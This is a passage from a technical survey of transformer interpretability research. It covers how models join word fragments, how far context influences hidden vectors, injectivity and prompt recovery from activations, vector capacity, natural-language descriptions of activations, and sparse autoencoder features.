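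Busigin and Pinter disagree about how the MLP produces the word. They multiplied the layer-1 MLP's output at the last fragment by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at the normal value of 1, then declined. Because they found no step or threshold, they conclude that the MLP does not retrieve the word from a discrete table of keys and values.

The test does not fully support this conclusion. It scales the MLP's output after the MLP has computed it, so even if the MLP had looked up a stored vector for "poor", adding half of that vector and then all of it would change the similarity gradually. Scaling the information that enters the MLP would test more directly whether it has a threshold. Kaplan and colleagues had also described their lexicon as "soft", meaning that it combines several vectors to form a word and can store the same word in more than one layer.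 The new result is evidence against a strict dictionary, but their account did not require one.

Kaplan and colleagues placed detokenization in the early to middle layers because they could read the word from the vector there. But patching shows that, for two-fragment words in Llama2-7B, the vector at the last fragment already carries most of the information needed to determine the word after layer 2. The two findings are compatible because a vector can contain enough information to determine a word several layers before it resembles that word's embedding.

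### Longer words and other models

Words with more fragments take more layers to join. Busigin and Pinter compared words that differ only in their first fragment, such as "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion". They patched the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. For two-fragment words, the patch closed 80% of the gap by layer 2. A third fragment added about three layers, but each further fragment added less than one, so six-fragment words reached the same level by layer 6.

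The middle fragments pass along information from the first fragment. In the example, "ic" and "ipa" are the same tokens in both words, so their vectors can differ only because of what attention has brought from the first fragment. Replacing these vectors in the successful run with those from the failed run lowered canonicity at the last position, by up to 9% in three-fragment words and 21% in five-fragment words. Each middle position mattered for two or three layers, about one layer later than the position before it. So information about the start of a word reaches its end partly in steps, even though full attention could carry it there directly.

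Busigin and Pinter found the same division between attention and the MLP in all twelve models they tested, which come from eight families. The depth varied with how the model represents word order. Models with rotary position embeddings joined two fragments within a few layers, while those with learned position vectors needed five to ten. BLOOM, which uses ALiBi, a method that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, fell in between. The table lists the first layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap:

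| Model | Position method | Total layers | 2 fragments | 3 fragments | 4 fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama2-7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Neither model size nor training data separates the groups. Busigin and Pinter suggest that rotary heads can attend to the previous position in a single step, while models with learned vectors first have to compute which position that is. They have not tested this explanation.

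### How local the early layers are

If early layers mostly join fragments, they should depend mainly on nearby tokens. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) proposed that roughly the first 10–20% of layers specialise in this local processing, and that text more than about ten tokens back affects the vectors only in later layers. To test this, they cut long texts down to the last few tokens before a given position and compared the vector there with the one from the full text.

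The vectors were more similar in early layers than in later ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Keeping five tokens preserved the vector much better than keeping only the current one, even after the first layer. But the similarity was normally well below 1 even with ten tokens, so some distant information enters early. Nanda and colleagues therefore call this a "soft specialisation". Most of the decline in similarity happened over roughly the first ten layers, which suggests that distant text enters alongside nearby text rather than in a separate later stage.

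Word fragments fit the hypothesis best. After the first layer, their vectors were almost the same with ten tokens of context as with the full text, while the vectors of punctuation marks differed substantially. This is plausible because "tarian" means little until the model has joined it to "Liber", whereas the model can start collecting information about a clause in a comma's vector immediately.

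Busigin and Pinter provide independent support. They found a direction in the layer-2 vectors of isolated split words that separates successful from failed splits. The same direction ranked a successful split above a failed one 91% of the time when applied to new words inside Wikipedia sentences. It worked less well in deeper layers, where the vectors contained more information from the rest of the sentence.

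Attention weights are less direct evidence of how neighbouring tokens are joined. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that attention is more local in early layers. This locality is easier to see when attention sinks are excluded, because they receive 60% of all attention weight in the census in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), with the highest share in the early layers. Of the remaining weight across the model, about a third goes to the current token and the eight before it.

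Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found a preference for nearby and related tokens without running any text. They split the attention scores in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 into parts that depend on the tokens, on their positions, or on both. The part that compares two tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$T_{ij} = \frac{e_i W_{QK}\, e_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j},$$

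where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the token embeddings, $W_{QK}$ combines a head's query and key matrices, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ come from normalisation. In one head, they fixed "iens" as the current token and computed this score for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The fragment "sap" came first, for "sapiens", and "Al" second, for "Aliens". The position terms in turn favour close tokens.

The patching results make it unlikely that this one layer contains the main mechanism, at least in larger versions of GPT-2, although Kamoda and colleagues thought it might. In GPT-2 Large and XL, patching the residual stream after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap, compared with 60.5% in Llama2-7B. An attention head can give more weight to the right fragment long before the model has joined the fragments into a word.

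### Other languages and single characters

Busigin and Pinter's method requires a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it excludes rare words, technical terms and many names, which are the words that most need joining. They also tested only English. Low canonicity does not necessarily mean that the model has lost the word, since it might represent the word in another usable form.

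Tokens may be harder to join into words in other languages. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) applied the method of Kaplan and colleagues to low-resource languages, for which little training text exists. About a third of the candidate words failed to form a usable vector, and the problem was much worse in smaller models.

Splitting English text in unusual ways does little harm to performance on whole tasks. Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks. The models kept up to 93.4% of their original performance when the text was split into tokens at random, and up to 90.8% when each character was its own token. A failed split such as "advance" + "d" is therefore probably less harmful inside a long question than on its own.

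In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how three models handle text split into single characters. They gave the models questions in this form and checked whether the original tokens appeared among the five closest matches to any vector. At the best layer, they recovered between 51% and 97% of the tokens. Removing the directions of these tokens from the early layers sharply reduced accuracy, which indicates that the models use the recovered words. Preventing characters of the same word from attending to each other in the first five layers reduced recovery.

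Recovery alone does not predict how much a model's score drops with character input. On the ARC-Easy questions, Qwen2.5-7B had a recovery of 54% and lost only 2.3 percentage points, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B had a recovery of 70% and lost 35.8 points.

### What smaller tokens cost when the window is finite

Splitting text more finely also reduces how much of it fits in a window, and it can make prediction harder even if the window grows to compensate. *Effective Context in Transformers* (Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten, 2026) proves this for artificial sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the last $k$ symbols. The operation, called fragmentation, replaces each symbol with a block of $M$ smaller ones without losing information.

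Suppose a sequence repeats the symbols c, d, b, a, with the codes a = 00, b = 01, c = 10 and d = 11. A predictor given the previous symbol is always right. In bits, the sequence is 10 11 01 00, repeated. The last three bits always contain one complete earlier symbol, but a predictor given only those bits can't determine what follows 101. If the bits are divided into symbols as 10|1, the next bit completes d and is 1. If they are divided as 1|01, the next bit starts a new symbol and is 0. The bits 010 are ambiguous in the same way. Half of all predictions are therefore between two equally likely bits, which adds an average loss of one bit per original symbol.

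A fourth bit would resolve this simple cycle, but in general the penalty can persist. Let $\mathcal{L}(w)$ be the lowest achievable loss with a window of $w$ symbols, and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{frag}}(Mw)$ the loss with the same nominal window in fragments, both in bits per original symbol. Fesharaki and colleagues prove that

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{frag}}(Mw) - \mathcal{L}(w) = \underbrace{\sum_{\theta=2}^{M} I\big(X_\theta;\, X_{1-Mw}^{\theta-Mw-1} \,\big|\, X_{\theta-Mw}^{\theta-1}\big)}_{\text{context deficit}} + \underbrace{M\, I\big(\Theta;\, X_\Theta \,\big|\, X_{\Theta-Mw}^{\Theta-1}\big)}_{\text{phase ambiguity}}.$$

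$X$ stands for the fragments, and its superscripts and subscripts mark the ends of a stretch. $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The context deficit arises because a window that ends inside a symbol also cuts off the start of an older one. It disappears when $w$ is larger than $k$. The phase ambiguity is how much harder prediction becomes when the target's place $\Theta$ within its block is unknown, as in the example.

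Neither term can be negative, so fragmentation never lowers the best possible loss. In an experiment with small transformers, the model trained on fragments settled at a higher loss even though its window covered all the relevant history. This may help explain why models that read bytes or characters have lagged behind models that read larger tokens. But the phase term cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about where the symbols begin, so it should shrink when spaces or a long context reveal the boundaries.

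A fixed window covers more text when its tokens are larger. Fesharaki and colleagues measured this on Wikipedia articles with several common tokenizers. A window of 128 tokens reliably covered about 380 to 640 characters, or three to five characters per token. Average token length is not enough to predict this benefit, because a window that happens to contain many short tokens may miss text needed for the prediction. Fesharaki and colleagues prove that good predictors exist for such windows, but not that training a transformer will find them.

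## How much of the context one vector holds

At the last fragment of a split word, one vector can carry enough information for the model to treat the fragments as a whole word. The vector at position 5,000 of a long text has 5,000 tokens in its prefix, and how much of them it "holds" depends on the meaning of the word. Four relations between a vector and its prefix are easy to confuse:

| Relation | Meaning | How to test it |
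|---|---|---|
| Dependence | A change in the prefix can change the vector | Edit the text and compare the vectors |
| Identification | Different prefixes always give different vectors | Search for two texts with the same vector |
| Readability | Some specified method can extract a fact about the prefix from the vector | Give the method the vector and check its answers |
| Use | The model's output changes because of that information | Alter the information in the vector and observe the output |

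The toy model of "river bank" has one attention head and no position information, so "river savings bank" and "savings river bank" both give the vector (1.75, 1.75) at "bank". This vector depends on both earlier words but does not identify their order. "Savings bank" gives (1.67, 2.00) and "savings savings bank" gives (1.50, 2.00), so in these two cases the number of times "savings" occurred can be read from the first coordinate. But the toy neuron is active only when the first coordinate is the larger one, so it outputs 0 in both cases and does not use the difference.

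### How much a word's vector varies

Before models such as BERT, language software mostly relied on static vectors, which are the same for every occurrence of a word. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, asked how well a static vector could replace the contextual ones in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model. For each word $w$ and layer, the measure is

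$$\mathrm{MEV}(w) = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of a matrix that contains the word's vectors from different sentences. It gives the share of their variance that lies along the single best direction.

Even unrelated words have similar vectors in these models. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity of two random words was almost 1. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the share that one direction explains for randomly chosen words. The remainder averaged less than 5% in every layer of all three models.

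This well-known figure is the difference between two shares of variance. If one direction explained 60% of the variance for "bank" and 56% for random words, the figure would be 4%. It shows that a word's own static vector explains little beyond what a single direction explains for any set of words, not that 95% of each vector comes from context.

Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, examined what a word's grammatical role adds to its vector in six pretrained transformers. They averaged the vectors of word $i$ in grammatical class $c$ over different contexts and split this average into parts:

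$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c).$$

For "walk" as a verb, $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha$ is what "walk" shares across its noun and verb uses, $\beta$ is what verbs share, and $\gamma$ is the remainder specific to this combination. The remainder was present in all six models and grew from layer to layer, so context does more than add a fixed "verb" component to a fixed "walk" component.

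These averages leave out what is specific to a single text. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) measures that variation in 14 decoder models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. It groups positions by the token that comes next and compares their vectors near the end of the network. Differences between positions with the same next token made up 79–91% of the total variance in 13 of the models and 69% in GPT-2 XL. If the vectors represented only the next token, there would be no such differences. Some of the differences must reflect how certain the model is and which other continuations it assigns probability to, so not all of this variance is information about the earlier text beyond what the prediction needs.

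The share also depends on the word. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, split the average squared length of a word's vectors into the squared length of their mean and their variance around it. In a middle layer of BERT, variance made up 51% of the total for "once" but only 17% for "winked". Ethayarajh had also found that the most context-specific vectors were those of words such as "the" and "of", which have few meanings but occur in many different contexts. In the six models Yamagiwa and Shimodaira tested, the variance within each token's vectors also grew with depth, relative to the variance between tokens.

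However, variance measures the size of the differences between vectors, not how much information those differences carry. A large difference might reflect only whether the text is fiction or computer code, while tiny differences could distinguish millions of prefixes.

### How far back the influence reaches

To measure how dependence falls with distance, Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, swapped single words in 600-word texts. They recorded how much each unit of GPT-2 changed at the swapped word and at every later position. The average change at distance $\Delta$, written $\theta(\Delta)$, is the unit's integration window. A mixture of a power law and an exponential fitted it best:

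$$\frac{\theta(\Delta)}{\theta(0)} \approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}.$$

The exponential part describes the effect of the nearest words, and the power law describes the slower decline at longer distances. In early layers, typical values were $c \approx 0.11$, $a \approx 1.0$ and $b \approx 4.4$. With these values, a word ten places back has about 1% of the effect it has at its own position, and a word 100 places back has about 0.1%. In late layers, $c$ was about 0.25 and $a$ about 0.5, which gives roughly 7% and 2% at the same distances. These figures combine medians from neighbouring layers, so they indicate only the order of magnitude.

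The windows of later layers also followed the structure of the text. Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five 12-word sentences without punctuation or capital letters. In the later layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA, a word's influence fell at sentence boundaries by more than distance alone would explain. An untrained model showed neither pattern and integrated evenly over its whole input, so training had produced both.

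Context length probing measures how much of this influence matters to the model's output. The experimenter gives a model only the last $c$ tokens before a target and compares its prediction with the one from the longest context available. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, did this for every $c$ up to 1,023 with two GPT-2 models and GPT-J. Most of the improvement in prediction came as the context grew from 8 to 256 tokens. For most parts of speech, the loss levelled off after 16 to 64 tokens. Proper nouns were the hardest words to predict from a short context, but predictions of them kept improving, and beyond 162 tokens they were easier to predict than common nouns.

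A distant token can strongly affect a particular prediction while barely changing the average loss. When Cífka and Liutkus examined the prediction of "birds" after "mortally afraid of", a few words changed the prediction most, including "owl" and "swoop" several lines earlier. Their models are old and small, and they tested only eight documents, but the result shows why average loss is a poor guide to whether a vector holds a specific fact from far back.

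Preliminary work at Anthropic from September 2025 suggests that vectors come to represent more of a text's meaning as the text goes on. Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee compared the sparse autoencoder features active in English and French versions of the same paragraphs. They measured overlap as the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. The overlap was usually higher between the last sentences of the two versions than between the first.

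Features that fire at late positions whatever the text is about could produce the same result. To check this, Jermyn and Gurnee compared unrelated English and French texts. The features of the last sentences overlapped less than those of the first, so late features appear more specific to the content. They interpret this as a sign of richer understanding later in the context, and present it as an early result to share with colleagues.

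This growth seems to have a limit in each layer. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of Llama 3.2-1B's vectors at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. Entropy measures how varied the vectors at a position are across 262,144 texts. The entropy levelled off as the position increased, and it did so at later positions in deeper layers.

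### The injectivity theorem

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prefixes almost never end in exactly the same vector in a causal transformer, provided that the model computes with exact real numbers. Injective means that no two inputs have the same output. The result holds even though attention averages many vectors into one and normalisation discards part of what it receives.

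Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final-layer vector at the last position of a prompt $s$, in a model with parameters $\theta$. After any finite number $T$ of training steps, the theorem guarantees with probability one that

$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all prompts up to a fixed maximum length.

The proof requires every component of the model to be real-analytic, which means that around any point a convergent power series describes it exactly. Exponentials, polynomials and the smooth activation functions of current models qualify. The function $\max(0,x)$ in the original transformer does not, because it has a corner at zero. For two fixed prompts, the squared distance

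$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert_2^2$$

is then an analytic function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. On a line, for example, an analytic function that is not zero everywhere can be zero only at isolated points, whereas $\max(0,x)$ is zero along half of the line.

To rule out the case of zero everywhere, Nikolaou and colleagues need one choice of parameters that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, they switch off the rest of the network so that only the token's embedding and position remain. If the prompts differ earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first token that differs. This step fails for the toy model because it has a single attention layer and no position information, so no choice of parameters could separate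 "river savings bank" from "savings river bank".

The initial parameters must also come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Such a distribution assigns probability zero to any set without volume, including the set of parameters that make two given prompts collide. There are finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

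After any finite number of gradient descent steps, the probability that the parameters lie in such a set is still zero. Each step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\eta$ is a step size between 0 and 1. Nikolaou and colleagues show that, outside a set of parameters with zero volume, this operation cannot reduce a region of parameter space to zero volume. The probability distribution of the parameters therefore still has a density after each step, whatever training texts the step uses.

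von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to each layer separately and to smooth optimisers such as Adam. The extension leaves out gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are common in practice. The theorem also sets no minimum distance: two vectors that first differ in the fiftieth decimal place count as distinct.

Measured distances are much larger than that. Nikolaou and colleagues took the last token's vector from each of 100,000 prompts and compared about 5 billion pairs in each of six models. They counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, and found no collisions among more than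 343 billion pairs.

von Strauss found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models either, at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits a few appeared, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had also used 4-bit rounding and seen none, but they rounded the model's weights, whereas von Strauss rounded the vectors themselves.

The two papers measure the separation between vectors differently, so their results for long prompts may not conflict. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance between vectors rose with prompt length and then levelled off. Von Strauss reports that separation shrinks as contexts grow, but measures it as distance per differing token. Longer prompts usually differ in more tokens, so this measure can fall even when the vectors stay equally far apart.

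### Recovering a prompt from its vectors

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its internal vectors. It needs the vectors of all positions at one layer. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". The first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs the model on each candidate and finds that "a" reproduces the vector. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c" and compares the second vector from each with the one it was given. The algorithm uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

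On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. SIPIT also recovered every token from 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B, trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, independently recovered prompts from the final-layer vectors of GPT-2. At each position, their search chooses an actual token only at the end of the optimisation. In its most thorough setting, it recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly, and most of its failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. In their comparison, SIPIT recovered 100% of the 10-token prompts and was at least 27 times faster.

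Both methods work because, once the earlier tokens are known, each vector is needed to identify only one more. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, that means checking at most 20 × 50,257, or about a million, candidates. With only the last vector, there are $50{,}257^{20}$ possible prompts, about $10^{94}$. The theorem implies that only one of them matches exactly, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of finding it to future work. SIPIT's perfect recovery is therefore strong evidence that a full set of stored vectors is as sensitive as the text itself, but much weaker evidence about what any single vector contains.

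### What fits into 65,536 bits

A real vector has limited precision. If it consists of $d$ numbers of $b$ bits each, it can take at most $2^{db}$ different values. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, derive a bound on the number of tokens $n$ that it can encode with a vocabulary of size $|V|$:

$$n \le \frac{d\,b}{\log_2 |V|}.$$

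A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, so the vector has room for at most about 4,200 tokens at that rate. There are more possible prompts of 4,300 tokens than possible vectors, so some of these prompts must share the same vector. A prompt of a million tokens can carry about 240 times as many bits as the vector.

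Most of the prompts in this count are random strings. Ordinary text is more predictable. In experiments by Kuratov and colleagues, a token of book text carried only about 3 bits for Llama-3.1-8B. At that rate, the limit would be roughly 21,000 tokens, still a small fraction of current context windows.

The theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited digits, so none of this contradicts it. Rounding is not an analytic function, and it can map two different vectors to the same one. Nikolaou and colleagues themselves list rounding as one way to produce collisions.

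The calculation is also consistent with the tests finding no collisions, because they cover a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. If a program assigned every text a random 64-bit number, the chance of even one match among the 5 billion pairs formed by 100,000 texts would be about 1 in 4 billion, although 64 bits have room for only four arbitrary tokens. Distinct vectors for 100,000 prompts therefore rule out severe loss of information, but they do not show that each vector contains the whole text. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". That holds for the exact vectors of the theorem, but the tests cannot establish it for long prompts at 16-bit precision.

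Kuratov and colleagues measured how much text a model can recover from one vector. They froze the model, placed a single trainable vector before a text, and adjusted the vector until the model predicted the text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for up to 1,568 tokens of book text, with at least 99% of tokens correct, but only up to 792 tokens of random words. The two results were similar when measured in bits, about 4,900 and 4,500, or around 7% of the vector's nominal capacity, so the limit depends on how unpredictable the text is rather than on its length.

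The model did not compute these vectors from text, so they show what a vector could hold, not what vectors normally hold. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progressive Cramming* that the accuracy test supplied the correct earlier tokens at every step. When the model had to continue from its own output, accuracy on 1,568-token texts fell from 99.96% to 40%, because an error in the first tokens led to errors in the rest. When they added tokens one at a time and required perfect output at each stage, they stored an average of 1,438 tokens with no errors.

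They then tested whether the model could use such a vector for anything besides reciting the text. Placing the vector before a multiple-choice question lowered accuracy, even though the original text was still in the prompt. On tasks that required the model to write an answer, performance collapsed almost entirely. Preventing other positions from attending to the vector in the early layers restored performance. A vector can make a model recite a text perfectly without providing the text in a form the model can reason with.

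### Reading a vector in words

Each linear probe that revealed token erasure tests for one kind of information that the researcher chose in advance. A more ambitious method describes a vector in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models at Anthropic to do this. One model, the verbaliser, receives a vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the vector from the description alone.

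The verbaliser reads one vector from one position and layer at a time. It has no access to the text or to neighbouring vectors. Training rewards the pair for a small reconstruction error, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $h$ is the vector, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average vector. Both models begin as copies of the model under study. They first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text up to each position, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

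A score of 0.7 means that the description accounts for 70% of the vector's variance, not that it contains 70% of the context. The remaining 30% may include the small differences that distinguish one prefix from another. The description is also too short to reproduce the long contexts in the training data, although it sometimes quotes a sentence word for word.

The descriptions recovered the topic and genre of a text, and traits of the user such as gender or occupation, from single vectors. Some of the information in them was not in the text. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. The researchers later found faulty training data that explained the behaviour, in which English translations of foreign prompts were paired with answers in the original language.

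The descriptions are much less reliable on details than on themes. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the theme of the text were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about other details. One text was about Korean historical records, and its description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for repeated themes instead of relying on any one description.

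Other researchers repeated the training with Anthropic's published code on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed the summaries used at the start. When every summary ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Deliberately false summaries had a more lasting effect. A pair of models that started from them reached an FVE of 0.68, almost equal to the normal version's 0.70, but only 0.7% of its claims were true. Even in the normal version, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

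A good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that a description is true. One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last token correctly. When the researchers trained a version only on the part of each summary about the end of the text, it still reached 0.67. For this model, most of the variance that words can capture seems to concern the current token and its immediate surroundings. The experiment used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own run on the same model, and its descriptions were far less accurate than those for Opus 4.6, so the exact rates may not apply to larger models.

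The verbaliser is also a full language model with its own knowledge, so it may infer something from a vector that the original model never worked out. A true description therefore doesn't show that the original model uses the information described. To test whether it does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it". The description of the vector at the line break mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit theme in the description with a mouse theme and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. Then they added the difference between the two to the model's own vector at that single position.

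In about half of the attempts, the model changed its rhyme to "mouse" or "house". The vector at the line break therefore carries a plan that affects the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the other attempts may have failed because the plan matters more at a different layer or is spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction is imperfect.

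## What a feature at a single position stands for

When a sparse autoencoder feature is active at one position, it may concern the token there, the text before it, or both. A researcher can find out which by changing the token in the same kind of text, then keeping the token and changing the text around it.

### Token, context and token-in-context features

| Kind of feature | When it is active | Example |
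|---|---|---|
| Token feature | On one token, in any text | "P" at the start of a word |
| Context feature | On most tokens, in one kind of text | DNA sequences, base64 |
| Token-in-context feature | On one token, in one kind of text | "the" in mathematics, "<" in HTML |

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on a one-layer transformer and found a DNA feature, which responds to long strings of the letters A, C, G and T. The feature may stay off for the first few tokens of a sequence, because tokens such as "CAT" also occur in ordinary text. It also fires on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the DNA letters begin. Turning it off there made the model worse at predicting those letters, so the feature represents what is likely to come next as well as what the text already contains.

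The number of token-in-context features surprised the researchers. One dictionary had over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different setting. The feature for "the" in mathematical text makes words such as "denominator" more likely to come next. It also fires on "special" and "this" where a mathematical noun should follow, so the boundaries between the three kinds of feature are loose.

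The kind of feature that appears depends partly on the size of the dictionary. For example, base64 encodes computer data as strings of letters and digits. A dictionary of 512 features had a single feature for all base64 text, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to readable text. The digit feature is useful for predicting the next token because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so the token after a single digit can't be another digit.

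The small dictionaries also had features that fired on every instance of one token, such as "P". These were puzzling because a model can predict what usually follows "P" from a bigram table, without using MLP neurons. In larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many features for "P" in different contexts, with different effects on the prediction, and concluded that the small dictionary had merged them. An apparent token feature may therefore be several token-in-context features that the autoencoder was too small to separate.

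### How an MLP combines many tokens

Bricken and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why such features are common. An attention head mostly relates the position it attends from to one position it attends to at a time, and its output is the sum of these pairwise contributions. An MLP neuron can apply a threshold to the sum, so its response depends on a conjunction of many tokens.

Suppose an attention head attends equally to the last four tokens and outputs the fraction of them that could be DNA. A neuron that computes $\max(0,\ \text{fraction} - 0.8)$ outputs 0 if three of the four tokens could be DNA and 0.2 if all four could, so no single token can activate it alone. Another neuron could add a signal for "the" to a signal for mathematical text and subtract 1, so that it is active only when both are present.

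### 10,000 features or 200

If a model distinguishes 100 tokens in each of 100 kinds of text, a code with a separate feature for every combination needs 100 · 100 = 10,000 features. A factored code has one feature for each token and one for each kind of text, so it needs only 100 + 100 = 200, and it represents "the" in mathematics by activating two of them. According to an essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles, a factored code is also easier to interpret, because researchers can study each component separately.

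The factored code has a limitation. If a later step reads a score $z$ from it linearly, the token and the kind of text contribute independently, so

$$z(\text{the, maths}) + z(\text{a, law}) = z(\text{the, law}) + z(\text{a, maths}).$$

A prediction that breaks this equation needs a conjunction somewhere, but many predictions don't need one. Bricken and colleagues found a "the" feature for abstract algebra that favours "subgroup" and another for field theory that favours "Lagrangian". A factored code could produce much the same result if its "the" feature made all nouns more likely and its algebra feature made all algebraic terms more likely.

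The sparsity penalty favours conjunctions, so finding one in a dictionary does not settle whether the model represents it as a single direction. Suppose the model's vector is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "the" and one for mathematics. An autoencoder can rebuild the vector from two features, one for each direction, with activations that sum to 2, or from a single feature that points between them, with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The single feature has the lower penalty, so a large enough dictionary may list 10,000 conjunctions for a model that uses 200 directions. Bricken and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to describe these features as one family with two parameters, a token and a context.

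The model's own vectors provide better evidence. If the model represents token and context separately (a factored code), moving from legal to mathematical text shifts the vectors of "the" and "a" by the same amount in the same direction. If each combination of token and context has its own unrelated direction, the two shifts are unrelated. A factored code also occupies far fewer dimensions, and patching only the context part from one token to another should transfer the subject matter without changing the token.

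In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) used the number of dimensions to test whether small transformers trained on artificial sequences learn a joint or a factored code. Five hidden processes generated each sequence, and each token stood for one combination of their outputs, without showing which part came from which process. Three numbers describe the state of each process, but the third follows from the other two. A joint code, which represents every combination of states, therefore varies in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while a factored code, which represents each process separately, varies in $5 \cdot (3-1) = 10$.

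Capturing 95% of the variance in the model's vectors took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 after. The vectors had only 120 dimensions, which is too few for the full joint code, but models with 480 dimensions gave similar results. When the researchers varied one process and held the other four fixed, the vectors changed along directions nearly perpendicular to those for the other processes.

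They then replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the five processes, because evidence that a token is random changes what it implies about all of them, and a factored code loses that information. The models still compressed their vectors to about ten dimensions early in training, but those trained with heavy noise later used more.

Words and subjects are also correlated in natural text. For example, "denominator" is rare outside mathematics. A large model may therefore well use a mixture of both codes. Houghton and colleagues found a remainder for each combination of word and grammatical class, which also suggests a mixture, because a purely factored code would not have one.

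### Features of the model or of the text

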